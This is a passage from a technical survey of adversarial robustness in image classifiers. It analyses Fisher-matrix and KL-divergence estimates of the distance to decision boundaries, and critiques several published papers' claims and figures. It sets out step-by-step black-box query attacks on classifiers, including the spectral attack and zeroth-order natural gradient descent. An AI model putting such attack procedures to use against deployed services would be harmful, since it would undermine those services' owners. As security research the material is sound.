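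The defence is weaker in measurements than in theory. The argument that it slows down gradient estimation requires the apparent gradient to point more than 90 degrees away from the true one. For ten ImageNet images, the average angles ranged from about 24 to 84 degrees, so the apparent gradient still pointed partly in the right direction. A separate theorem covers attacks that try random changes and keep the helpful ones. If the changes are very small, the attacker misjudges at least a fraction of them equal to the angle between the two gradients divided by 180 degrees, or 28% at 50 degrees.

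Javeri and colleagues tried two attacks adapted to defences of this kind, both built on Square Attack and run against ViT-B/16. One averages ten outputs for each query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. Averaging counters randomness, but here the ten outputs are identical, so it mostly uses up queries. The other, called Pendulum, reverses the direction of the search when progress stalls, and succeeded on 30.1%. The ordinary ℓ∞ version of Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against the same defended network, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows how it works and designs around it. The reported tests also include no attack that uses only labels. Such an attack would get the same answers with or without the defence, which never changes the top label.

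## Measuring change by the divergence between output distributions

The first-order distance compares the predicted class with one other class at a time. Another approach uses KL divergence to measure how far a perturbation moves the whole output distribution. For small perturbations, the divergence depends on the Fisher matrix, whose largest eigenvalue gives the output's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. This eigenvalue and the divergence needed to change the label together give an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary. The estimate works well close to the boundary but badly for inputs that the model classifies with high confidence.

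### Expanding the divergence

Write p_k(x) for the probability of class k at input x. A perturbation δ causes the divergence

KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x+δ)) = Σ_k p_k(x) [log p_k(x) − log p_k(x + δ)]

A second-order Taylor expansion approximates each log-probability by its value, slope and curvature at x:

log p_k(x + δ) ≈ log p_k + ∇log p_k · δ + ½ δᵀ(∇² log p_k)δ

Here ∇² log p_k is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. The value log p_k cancels in the divergence, which leaves a first-order and a second-order term.

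The first-order term is −Σ_k p_k ∇log p_k · δ. Since ∇log p_k = ∇p_k / p_k, it equals −∇(Σ_k p_k) · δ. The probabilities add up to 1 at every input, so this gradient is zero and the term vanishes. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to trace a language model's predictions back to words in its prompt, and explains the vanishing term geometrically. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so δ = 0 is a minimum, where the slope must be zero.

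For the second-order term, the second derivative of a log-probability splits into two parts:

∇² log p_k = ∇²p_k / p_k − (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ

Multiplying by p_k and adding over the classes turns the first part into the second derivative of Σ_k p_k, which is again zero. Only the second part remains:

KL(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x+δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Σ_k p_k (∇log p_k)(∇log p_k)ᵀ

F is the Fisher matrix. It describes the divergence to second order but contains only first derivatives. Liu and colleagues point out that the network's second derivatives drop out. A black-box attacker therefore needs only the first derivatives of the log-probabilities, and can estimate them from pairs of queries.

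### Where the label covariance comes in

Softmax makes each log-probability equal to its logit minus a term that all classes share. The gradient of log p_k is therefore ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j, the slope of logit k minus the average slope. This makes F the covariance of the logit slopes when the class is drawn at random from the model's output, and in matrix form

F = JᵀBJ, with B = diag(p) − ppᵀ

J is the logit Jacobian, a K × d matrix whose row k holds the slopes of z_k, and B is the label covariance.

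The entries of Jδ are the changes in the logits, and δᵀFδ is the variance of those changes under p. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a perturbation changes the three logits by −0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average change is −0.12 and the variance is 0.0156. The approximate divergence is half the variance, or 0.0078, and the exact value is 0.0081. If all three logits rose by the same amount, the variance would be zero and the output distribution would not change.

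With two classes, F reduces to p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the margin. With K classes, F has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and 3,072 input dimensions, so there are at least 3,063 independent directions in which perturbing an image causes no divergence to second order.

F can also be used to calculate how much less random noise changes the output than a well-chosen perturbation of the same length. Liu and colleagues show that the average divergence over random directions is proportional to the trace of F, the sum of its eigenvalues. For perturbations of length r in d dimensions, the average is r² tr(F)/(2d), while the worst direction gives r² λmax/2, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. With ten classes the trace is at most 9λmax, so on CIFAR-10, where d = 3072, the worst direction causes at least 341 times as much divergence as the average one.

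### The smallest change that reaches a given divergence

An eigenvector of F is a direction that F rescales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Among all perturbations of length r, those along the top eigenvector v cause the largest approximate divergence, ½λmax r², a result that Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, also use. The smallest perturbation that reaches a divergence c is therefore

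δ = ±√(2c/λmax) v

The formula does not determine the sign of δ, because δ and −δ give the same value of δᵀFδ. A black-box attacker can query the input shifted by δ and by −δ, then keep the point where the originally predicted class has the lower probability.

A distance estimate also needs a value for c. Let p₁ be the highest probability and p₂ the second highest. For the label to change, some rival has to catch up with the top class. Among all distributions in which the top two classes tie, the one closest to p splits p₁ + p₂ equally between them and leaves the other probabilities alone. Its divergence from p is

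c = p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₁+p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂/(p₁+p₂))

If a network assigns "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a tie between "cat" and "dog" at 0.49 each requires a divergence of 0.402, and a tie between "cat" and "fox" at 0.46 each requires 0.541. The tie with the runner-up always requires the smaller divergence, so no label flip is possible below that value for any network. A flip may require a larger divergence, because the network may be unable to produce the closest tied distribution.

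If the quadratic approximation were exact, √(2c/λmax) would be a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary. It is only an estimate, because the approximation can become inaccurate well before the boundary.

### From virtual adversarial training to the spectral attack

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used the divergence between output distributions to train networks. For each training input, their method looks for the small perturbation that changes the output distribution most, and penalises the network for the change. It compares the network's outputs at the perturbed and original inputs, so it also works on unlabelled data. It finds the perturbation's direction by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by a matrix and rescales the result until the vector lines up with the matrix's top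 eigenvector.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, turned the eigenvector into an attack, the one-step spectral attack. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random unit vector η.
2. Replace η by Fη, computed as the average over classes of (g_y · η)g_y, where g_y is the gradient of the loss for class y. This avoids storing the d × d matrix.
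3. Rescale η to length one and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Compare the loss at x + η with the loss at x, and reverse η if the loss has not risen.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, estimating the average in step 2 from about 200 random samples cut the time per image from 48 seconds to about 3.

They then searched along the eigenvector for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, and did the same along the gradient of the loss for comparison:

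| Data set | Mean shortest ℓ2 length, gradient | Mean shortest ℓ2 length, eigenvector | Success, gradient | Success, eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ImageNet | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector was better on all three data sets, but only slightly on ImageNet. With two classes there would be no difference, because the eigenvector and the gradient of either class's loss are both multiples of the margin gradient. Any advantage must therefore come from taking more than two classes into account.

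Two papers from 2026 build on the same matrix. Zhang and colleagues compute their robustness score by averaging λmax over a test set. Wei and colleagues generate training examples with the top eigenvector, which they compute from a K × K matrix that has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F. For a CIFAR-10 image, they decompose a 10 × 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 × 3,072 one. They aim to avoid "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss without changing the label. However, their algorithm adds the eigenvector without checking its sign, and a numerical routine can return either sign, so some of their training perturbations may push images away from the boundary.

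Their training step also uses only the sign of each eigenvector entry, to fit an ℓ∞ budget. With two classes, this gives the ℓ∞ perturbation with the largest approximate divergence, but with more classes it may not.

### The two-class logistic model

A two-class linear model shows how far the distance estimate can be off. Let the margin be w·x + b, so that the predicted class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) at margin m. The boundary is exactly m/‖w‖ away, and λmax = p(1 − p)‖w‖². In units of 1/‖w‖, the results are:

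| p | Divergence needed, c | Label variance, p(1 − p) | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.09 | 2.86 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.0099 | 11.3 | 4.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 0.0010 | 37.0 | 6.91 |

The estimate is nearly exact at p = 0.6, 30% too long at 0.9 and about two and a half times too long at 0.99. The model's logits are linear, so the whole error comes from the softmax. At p = 0.99 the label is almost certain and its variance is 0.0099, but the variance rises to 0.25 at the boundary, and F reflects only the starting value. At the true boundary, the quadratic formula gives 98% of the divergence when p = 0.6, 59% when p = 0.9 and only 16% when p = 0.99.

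As confidence grows, c levels off at ln 2 (about 0.693), while λmax shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−m). The estimate therefore grows exponentially with the margin, but the true distance, given by the margin formula, grows only in proportion to it.

The quadratic also gives the same divergence for a step toward the boundary as for a step of equal size away from it. At p = 0.9, it gives 0.368 for a step of 2.86 in either direction. The actual divergence is 0.69 for the step toward the boundary, which changes the label, and 0.19 for the step away, which raises the probability of the original class to 0.994.

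Measurements on real networks fit the logistic model better than the formula √(2c/λmax). Zhao and colleagues plotted the shortest successful perturbation against the logarithm of λmax for 800 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found a roughly linear decline. With c fixed, √(2c/λmax) would instead halve each time λmax quadrupled. In the logistic model, a confident input has λmax ≈ ‖w‖²e^(−m), so its true distance is about (2 ln‖w‖ − ln λmax)/‖w‖, which falls linearly with ln λmax.

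### Confidence is not distance

Doubling every logit makes a model more confident without moving its decision boundary. For the input at p = 0.9, it raises p to 0.988. The boundary is still 2.20 away in the original units, but the divergence-based estimate of that distance rises from 2.86 to 5.10, while the estimate from the margin formula stays the same.

Researchers disagree about whether high confidence indicates a stable region. Zhang and colleagues think it does, because the label variance is small there. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, conclude that inputs classified with very high confidence are vulnerable. They write the Fisher matrix in terms of the probabilities instead of the input, so its trace is Σ_k 1/p_k, and add this trace to the training loss to discourage extreme probabilities.

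The two calculations use different variables, and neither measures the distance to the decision boundary. At p = 0.99 the trace in terms of the probabilities is 101, because a small change in a rare class's probability causes a large divergence. But a unit change in the logit margin changes the probability by only about 0.0099, so the value in terms of the margin is 101 × 0.0099² ≈ 0.0099, which is the label variance. Shen and colleagues replace the eigenvalue for the input with the one for the probabilities, which leaves out how much the probabilities respond to the logits.

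In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, a smaller λmax did not reliably mean better resistance to attack. They trained the same type of CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, in several ways and measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5:

| Training method | Median λmax | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD (examples from repeated gradient steps) | 0.144 | 62.4% |
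| TRADES (adds a penalty on KL divergence) | 0.301 | 64.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, loss plus KL divergence | 0.113 | 70.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, top eigenvector | 0.029 | 70.5% |

The TRADES network had twice the median λmax of the PGD network but was more accurate under attack. The last two networks were almost equally accurate, although their median λmax differed by a factor of four. If c were the same for both, √(2c/λmax) would put the boundary twice as far away for the last network.

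A few images that the network classifies confidently can also dominate averages over a test set. For a ResNet-18 trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues report an average λmax of 0.01 but an average 1/λmax of about 24,500. The two averages can rank networks differently. Robustness is associated with a lower λmax and so a higher 1/λmax. On CIFAR-10, a vision transformer appeared more robust than a ResNet-18 by average λmax (0.61 against 0.77) but less robust by average 1/λmax (77 against 125).

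Still, a large λmax can be a useful sign that an input lies near a boundary. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial examples tend to have larger eigenvalues than ordinary images, as expected if their labels are less certain. They trained a detector on the 20 largest eigenvalues, although at most nine can be nonzero with ten classes. The detector's AUC ranged from 80% to 99% across five attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

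### Several classes can pull the eigenvector away from the nearest boundary

With more than two classes, the estimate can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose a model with linear logits returns 0.909 for "cat", 0.090 for "dog" and 0.001 for "fox". The "dog" logit rises by 1 per unit of the first feature, the "fox" logit rises by 6 per unit of the second, and the logits don't otherwise depend on the input. The "cat" logit exceeds the "dog" logit by 2.31 and the "fox" logit by 6.81, so the boundary with "dog" is 2.31 away and the one with "fox" is 1.14 away.

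The entries of F for the two features are 1² × 0.090 × 0.910 = 0.082 and 6² × 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.036. The top eigenvector therefore lies almost exactly along the first feature and points to "dog". A search in that direction finds a perturbation about twice as long as the minimum. The estimated length √(2c/λmax) is 3.09, which is even further from the minimum.

F gives "fox" little weight because even a large relative change in its tiny probability adds little to the divergence. But the boundary depends on the "fox" logit, which rises quickly enough to overtake "cat" first. The first-order distance avoids this mistake because it treats each rival separately. F uses the same measurements but combines them into one matrix, which discards the information about which rival is closest.

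### Other assumptions about the covariance

Several other matrices could replace the label covariance B between Jᵀ and J. Using the identity matrix gives JᵀJ, whose top eigenvector is the top singular vector of the Jacobian, the direction in which the logits move furthest in Euclidean distance. The identity matrix weights all logits equally, whatever their probabilities, as does the squared-slope measure that Jakubovitz and Giryes use. In the last example, it gives the two features values of 1 and 36, so it correctly picks "fox".

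But the identity also counts changes that have no effect on the output. Suppose all three logits rise by 10 per unit of a third feature. JᵀJ then assigns that feature a value of 300, and its top singular vector points along the feature, although moving in that direction leaves every probability unchanged. B removes such shared changes. Subtracting the average logit first would also remove them, which is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to assuming in B that all classes are equally likely.

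Zhang and colleagues show that λmax is at most 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k) times the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value. Their main text omits the factor of 2, but the proof in their appendix includes it. The factor is necessary, because a two-class model whose logits have equal and opposite slopes reaches the bound exactly.

For a model that predicts numbers instead of classes, a common assumption is that the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x) and a fixed covariance Σ. The divergence is then

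KL = ½ [f(x+δ) − f(x)]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [f(x+δ) − f(x)]

The divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two outputs, which gives more weight to changes where the output normally varies less. If two components of the output shift by 0.3 and 0.4 and have variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the divergence is ½(0.09/0.01 + 0.16/0.04) = 6.5, compared with 0.125 if both variances are 1. The formula is exact for any size of change in f, and swapping the two outputs doesn't change its value. For small δ it becomes ½ δᵀJᵀΣ⁻¹Jδ, where J is now the Jacobian of f.

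Σ is inverted in its formula and B is not, because f is the mean of the output and logits are not means. The probabilities are the mean of the one-hot label, so F can also be written as J_pᵀ diag(1/p) J_p, where J_p is the Jacobian of the probabilities. The matrix diag(1/p) acts as an inverse of the label covariance for changes that keep the total probability at 1. An auditor who combines the formula from one setting with the Jacobian from the other will give rare classes more weight when they should get less, or the reverse.

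### Other divergences

Several other measures of difference lead to the same Fisher matrix, up to a constant factor. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint. Squared Hellinger distance is ½ Σ_k (√p_k − √q_k)². If q differs from p by a small ε_k in each class, KL divergence is about ½ Σ ε_k²/p_k, and both of the others are about ⅛ Σ ε_k²/p_k. The matrices for the three measures therefore differ only by a factor of 4 and have the same top eigenvector.

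Total variation, ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|, grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation instead of its square, and for small δ it equals half the ℓ1 norm of BJδ. No single eigenvector maximises it, so finding the worst ℓ2 direction means comparing the possible patterns of rising and falling probabilities. Ten classes have up to 512 such patterns, counting opposite patterns once.

The table shows the values when a two-class output moves from (0.9, 0.1) to two nearby distributions. The last column gives the distance estimate for the logistic model at p = 0.99, where the true distance is 4.60:

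| Measure | Form for small δ | To (0.85, 0.15) | To (0.8, 0.2) | Estimated distance at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ½ δᵀFδ | 0.0109 | 0.0367 | 11.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ⅛ δᵀFδ | 0.0029 | 0.0100 | 12.5 |
| Squared Hellinger | ⅛ δᵀFδ | 0.0029 | 0.0101 | 13.5 |
| Total variation | ½ ‖BJδ‖₁ | 0.0500 | 0.1000 | 49.5 |

Reversing the order of the distributions in KL divergence gives an estimate of 18.1. All five estimates are far too large, because each extrapolates from a point where the probabilities barely change when the logits do. Total variation gives the worst estimate because it uses the slope of the probability itself.

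### How large is the third-order error?

Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the exact KL divergence and ½ δᵀFδ. They used 500 images and networks trained to resist the Carlini–Wagner attack, and limited the change in each pixel:

| Network and data | Pixel limit | Error in KL | λmax | Error divided by λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.000027 | 0.61 | 0.000044 |
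| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.00068 | 0.77 | 0.00088 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.000058 | 0.09 | 0.00064 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.0017 | 2.18 | 0.00077 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 4/255 | 0.0017 | 0.51 | 0.0033 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 76/255 | 0.000033 | 0.01 | 0.0033 |

They conclude from the small numbers in the last two error columns that the error can be ignored in practice. But dividing the error by λmax does not give it as a share of the divergence. λmax is a divergence per squared unit of input, so the ratio depends on the pixel scale. If pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, λmax would be 65,025 times smaller while the divergence and its error stayed the same, so the ratio for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would rise from 0.00088 to 57.

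The relative error is the error divided by the quadratic term ½ δᵀFδ, which depends on the direction of δ. The paper gives only the pixel limit, not how the perturbations were chosen. If every pixel changed by the full 8/255 with a random sign, the quadratic term would average ½ tr(F)(8/255)². With λmax = 0.77 and ten classes, this average is between 0.0004 and 0.0034, so an error of 0.00068 would be 20% to 180% of it. For perturbations along the top eigenvector, the quadratic term could be far larger and the same error negligible.

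Doubling a small perturbation multiplies the third-order error by about eight and the quadratic term by four, so the relative error roughly doubles. The accuracy of a distance estimate depends on the error at the decision boundary, which cannot be determined from errors measured at a fixed pixel limit. Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error, M d^(3/2)‖δ‖₂³/6, where M bounds the divergence's third derivatives. Someone with only black-box access does not know M, and the factor d^(3/2) is about 170,000 for a CIFAR-10 image.

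### Correcting for a Fisher matrix that changes along the way

F changes from point to point, so the best direction at x may not be the best a short distance away. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, treat F as a way of measuring length that varies over the input space. A geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest by this measure, and it is usually curved in pixel coordinates. They look for the point within a fixed ℓ2 distance of x that is furthest from x along a geodesic. Computing geodesics exactly would take too much computation, so they approximate the path with two straight steps.

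The first step v follows the top eigenvector at x, with the sign that lowers the probability of the original class more. For the second step w, they approximate F at x + v using the curvature at x. In coordinates where F at x becomes the identity on its nonzero directions, the squared length of the second step is about

‖w̄‖² + ⅓ w̄ᵀR_v w̄

where w̄ is w in the new coordinates and R_v combines the curvature of the space with the first step. If part of the ℓ2 budget is set aside for each step, the best w is again an eigenvector, this time of the corrected matrix.

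Tron and colleagues recomputed F after the first step in their experiments, so the results show the benefit of measuring again but do not test the curvature formula. On a small two-class network with two inputs, the two-step attack changed at most about half a percentage point more predictions than the one-step attack. In the region where the direction turns fastest, the gain was almost one point. On MNIST, the second step helped most at intermediate budgets and little at small ones, where one step was accurate enough. Tron and colleagues consider both approximations unreliable at the largest budgets.

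For the second step, an outsider would need a new set of queries around x + v. This step can correct the direction when the eigenvector turns from point to point, but in the logistic model the eigenvector points the same way everywhere, so the direction stays the same. Using geodesic length instead of KL divergence does not help in that model either. At p = 0.99, the geodesic length to the boundary is 1.37, and converting it to ordinary distance with the value of F at x gives 13.8, three times the true distance of 4.60.

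## Estimating the Fisher matrix by queries

An outsider can estimate the Fisher matrix from queries, but not entry by entry, because it has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. Zhang and colleagues estimate only the largest eigenvalue, λmax, and their estimates are hundreds of times too small. The same queries contain enough information to correct most of the error. Zeroth-order natural gradient descent, an attack from 2020, replaces the matrix with a simpler one built from a single gradient.

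### Squared slopes along random directions

The estimator of Zhang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Draw a random Gaussian vector and divide it by its length, which gives a unit vector u.
2. Query the model at x + hu and x − hu, with h around 0.001.
3. For each class k, compute the slope s_k = [log p_k(x + hu) − log p_k(x − hu)] / 2h.
4. Square the slopes and average them over the classes, weighted by the probabilities at x: Σ_k p_k s_k².
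5. Repeat for many random directions and keep the largest result.

The fourth step gives uᵀFu, the value of the Fisher matrix's quadratic form along u. For a unit vector u, this value is at most λmax, and it equals λmax when u is the top eigenvector. Each response contains the probabilities of all classes, so N directions take 2N + 1 queries regardless of the number of classes.

Zhang and colleagues compared the result with λmax computed from gradients, for ResNet-18 networks trained on chest X-rays and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Since the estimated distance to the boundary is √(2c/λmax), an eigenvalue that is too small makes the distance too long:

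| Data set | λmax from gradients | λmax from queries | Ratio | Distance too long by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 5.95 | 0.0056 | 1,060 | 33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 0.0032 | 230 | 15 |

The paper describes the query values as an order of magnitude lower, but the gap is two to three orders of magnitude. The distance formula already gives overestimates for confident predictions, and the error in the query values multiplies them.

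### Why random directions miss the largest eigenvalue

Let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of F and λ₁, λ₂, … their eigenvalues. Then

uᵀFu = Σ_i λ_i (u · v_i)²

The squared cosines (u · v_1)², …, (u · v_d)² add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d over random directions u. The average of uᵀFu is therefore tr(F)/d. F has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace lies between λmax and (K − 1)λmax. For a CIFAR-100 image with 3,072 input values, the average is between 1/3,072 and about 1/31 of λmax.

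Keeping the largest value instead of the average helps only a little. If F has a single nonzero eigenvalue, the best of 1,000 random directions gives about 12 times the average. With λmax = 0.73 and d = 3,072, that is 0.0029, close to the 0.0032 that Zhang and colleagues report. This agreement holds only if the images kept their original size. They enlarged the images in several other data sets to 224 × 224, which makes d 150,528. At that size, the best of 1,000 directions would give at most about 0.0007, even if all 99 eigenvalues were equal, so something else, such as numerical noise, would have to explain a value of 0.0032.

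Zhang and colleagues prove that the largest value converges to λmax as the number of directions grows. But the number they require is inversely proportional to the chance that a single direction gives a value close to λmax. If F has one nonzero eigenvalue and d is 3,072, the chance that a random direction gives at least half of λmax is less than 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰.

In their own experiments on synthetic matrices with d = 10,000, sampling F along 1,000 random directions underestimated λmax by 99.8% with ten classes and 97.2% with 1,000 classes. The error is slightly smaller with more classes because the trace is larger relative to λmax. Their black-box estimator samples F itself. When they have gradients, they instead sample a K × K matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues, which reduced the error to 13.9% with ten classes.

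### Recovering the trace and the eigenvalue

Multiplying the average by d corrects for the dimension:

tr(F) ≈ (d/N) Σ_i u_iᵀFu_i

This is Hutchinson's trace method, which averages a matrix's quadratic form over random vectors. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) uses it to build an unbiased estimator of the Fisher matrix for a network's weights rather than its inputs. For the input matrix, the relative sampling error is at most about the same as for the squared gradient length earlier, which is 10% with 200 directions.

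The trace only limits λmax to a range. Suppose a ten-class model has an estimated trace of 1.8, and a tie between the top two classes requires a divergence of 0.4. Then λmax lies between 0.2 and 1.8, and the distance estimate lies between 0.67 and 2.0. With 100 classes, the two ends of the distance range differ by a factor of about ten. The true value is near the lower end when one direction accounts for most of the output's sensitivity, because the trace is then close to λmax.

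An outsider can narrow the range without further queries by keeping the slopes of the classes separate. Over random unit directions, the product s_j s_k averages 1/d times the dot product of the gradients of log p_j and log p_k. The outsider can therefore estimate a K × K matrix with the entries

M_jk = √(p_j p_k) · (d/N) Σ_i s_ij s_ik

where s_ij is the slope of log p_j along direction i. This is an estimate of the small matrix that Zhang and colleagues and Wei and colleagues compute from gradients. Its diagonal adds up to the trace estimate above, and its largest eigenvalue estimates λmax.

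With ten classes and 200 directions, the error in λmax is about 10% if one eigenvalue dominates. If all nine nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the estimate is about 40% too large on average, because the largest of several noisy values tends to be too high. The estimated distance would then be about 15% too short. If a model spreads its probability over hundreds of classes, the estimate requires several times as many directions as classes. But as with the margin gradient, 200 directions are far too few to find the eigenvector of λmax.

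The correction also magnifies errors in the outputs. With λmax = 0.77 and d = 3,072, a typical slope along a random unit vector is about 0.016. At h = 0.001, the log-probabilities differ by about 0.00003 between the two queries, so a service that rounds to four decimals will usually return the same values for both. Independent errors of 0.0001 in the log-probabilities would add about 15 to a trace that might be near 1. Since u has length one, h is the distance the image moves, and the outsider can often use a longer step. At h = 0.1, the same errors would add only 0.0015.

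### Do the rankings survive?

Zhang and colleagues argue that their score is useful for auditing commercial services because its gradient-based and query-based versions lead to the same conclusions. Their evidence is that the network trained on medical images scores as more sensitive than the one trained on CIFAR-100 in both versions. With only two data sets, a meaningless score would get the order right half the time. The relative difference also changes a lot, with the medical network 8.2 times as sensitive using gradients but only 1.75 times using queries.

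An auditor will more often compare several models on the same images. The dimension d is then the same for every model and doesn't affect the ranking, but differences in how the eigenvalues are spread still can. Suppose one ten-class model has λmax = 0.5 and a trace of 0.6, while another has λmax = 0.3 and a trace of 1.5. Ranking by trace would rate the second model as more sensitive, although the first has the larger λmax.

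The paper also ranks architectures in theory, by multiplying upper bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change in its input. From most to least robust, the predicted order is ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer), ResNet-18, VGG16 and DenseNet121. On CIFAR-10, with networks trained to resist the Carlini–Wagner attack, the measurements were:

| Network | Predicted place | Average λmax | Average 1/λmax | Success of Carlini–Wagner attack |
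|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 1 | 0.61 | 77 | 39.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 0.77 | 125 | 23.0% |
| VGG16 | 3 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 4 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% |

The theory correctly places DenseNet121 last, but it puts VGG16 third, and VGG16 was the most robust network on all three measures. Zhang and colleagues call the theory largely consistent with these results. Of the six pairs of networks, it orders four correctly by average λmax and three by average 1/λmax, while guessing would get three right on average. In a second set of CIFAR-10 measurements, VGG16 had the lowest average 1/λmax of the four networks, so its rank seems to depend heavily on training. An upper bound limits how sensitive a network could be, and networks with similar bounds can end up with very different weights.

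All of these architecture measurements used gradients. They test whether λmax is a sensible robustness score, not whether queries can recover it.

### Zeroth-order natural gradient descent

In *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind the spectral attack, use the Fisher matrix to speed up an attack. They try to push the margin below zero while changing no pixel by more than ε.

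Ordinary gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the margin fastest per unit of Euclidean distance. Natural gradient descent measures the size of a step by the KL divergence it causes, so it moves along −F⁻¹g instead of −g, where g is the gradient of the margin. The spectral attack moves along the top eigenvector of F. Multiplying by F⁻¹ instead shrinks the step most along that eigenvector, because a small movement there causes a large divergence.

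In each round, the attack queries the current image and 40 randomly shifted copies. From the probabilities returned by these 41 queries, it uses one-sided differences to estimate both g and s, where s is the gradient of the correct class's log-probability.

The attack then replaces the Fisher matrix with the outer product ssᵀ, which uses only the correct class. This matrix has rank one and therefore no inverse, so the attack adds a small constant γ to the diagonal, a step known as damping. The inverse of the damped matrix has a simple formula:

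(ssᵀ + γI)⁻¹ = I/γ + [1/(‖s‖² + γ) − 1/γ] ssᵀ/‖s‖²

The inverse of the regularized Fisher estimate, ssᵀ + γI, divides the part of the gradient along s by ‖s‖² + γ and the rest by γ. Applying this inverse takes one dot product and a sum of two vectors, so the attack avoids storing a matrix with about 72 billion entries for an Inception-v3 image. After each step, the attack clips the perturbation so that no pixel changes by more than ε.

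Zhao and colleagues set γ to 0.01 and ε to 0.4 on MNIST and 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked 2,000 correctly classified images from each of the two smaller data sets and 1,000 from ImageNet. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (Inception-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ZOO* | 8,300 (100%) | 6,500 (99.8%) | 16,800 (98.9%) |
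| NES | 1,243 (98.2%) | 417 (98.9%) | 1,325 (94.6%) |
| Bandits | not tested | not tested | 791 (96.1%) |
| Natural gradient | 523 (98.7%) | 131 (99.2%) | 582 (97%) |

The new attack needed less than half as many queries as NES on every data set. At 41 queries a round, it took about three rounds on CIFAR-10 and 14 on ImageNet. It also needed fewer queries than NES on VGG networks, with 548 against 1,082 on MNIST and 152 against 381 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, changing the length of the random shifts from 0.01 to 1 made little difference, with averages between 582 and 626 queries.

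As with NES, a successful attack gives only a loose upper bound on the minimum distance. On ImageNet that bound is 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm, four times the limit Ilyas and colleagues used.

The large budget also affects comparisons with other attacks. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks, lists the ImageNet result with ε = 0.05, a quarter of the value that Zhao and colleagues give. It also lists Square Attack, which had an actual budget of 0.05, as succeeding on 99.7% of images against Inception-v3 with an average of 197 queries. Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates are comparable only when the attacks work under the same constraints.

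### What the rank-one matrix leaves out

Zhao and colleagues justify using only the correct class by pointing out that it usually has most of the probability. This argument overlooks how small its gradient then is. In a two-class model where the correct class has probability p, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)g, while the gradient of the other class's log-probability is −pg. Weighted by their probabilities, the two classes contribute

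p(1 − p)² ggᵀ and (1 − p)p² ggᵀ

to the Fisher matrix. The correct class therefore supplies a share of 1 − p, which is 10% when p = 0.9 and 1% when p = 0.99. The more confident the model, the less the correct class matters.

The attack also leaves out the weight p, so its matrix is (1 − p)²ggᵀ instead of p(1 − p)ggᵀ. At p = 0.9, the factor is 0.01 instead of 0.09. Sun shows that this kind of outer product is unbiased if the label is drawn at random from the model's probabilities, but biased if the label is fixed. In this example, a random draw gives a factor of 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, which averages to the correct 0.09.

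Zhao and colleagues chose the outer product because it needs no extra queries. But if the service returns all the probabilities, the full sum over classes needs none either, as Zhang and colleagues' estimator shows.

### Where the saving comes from

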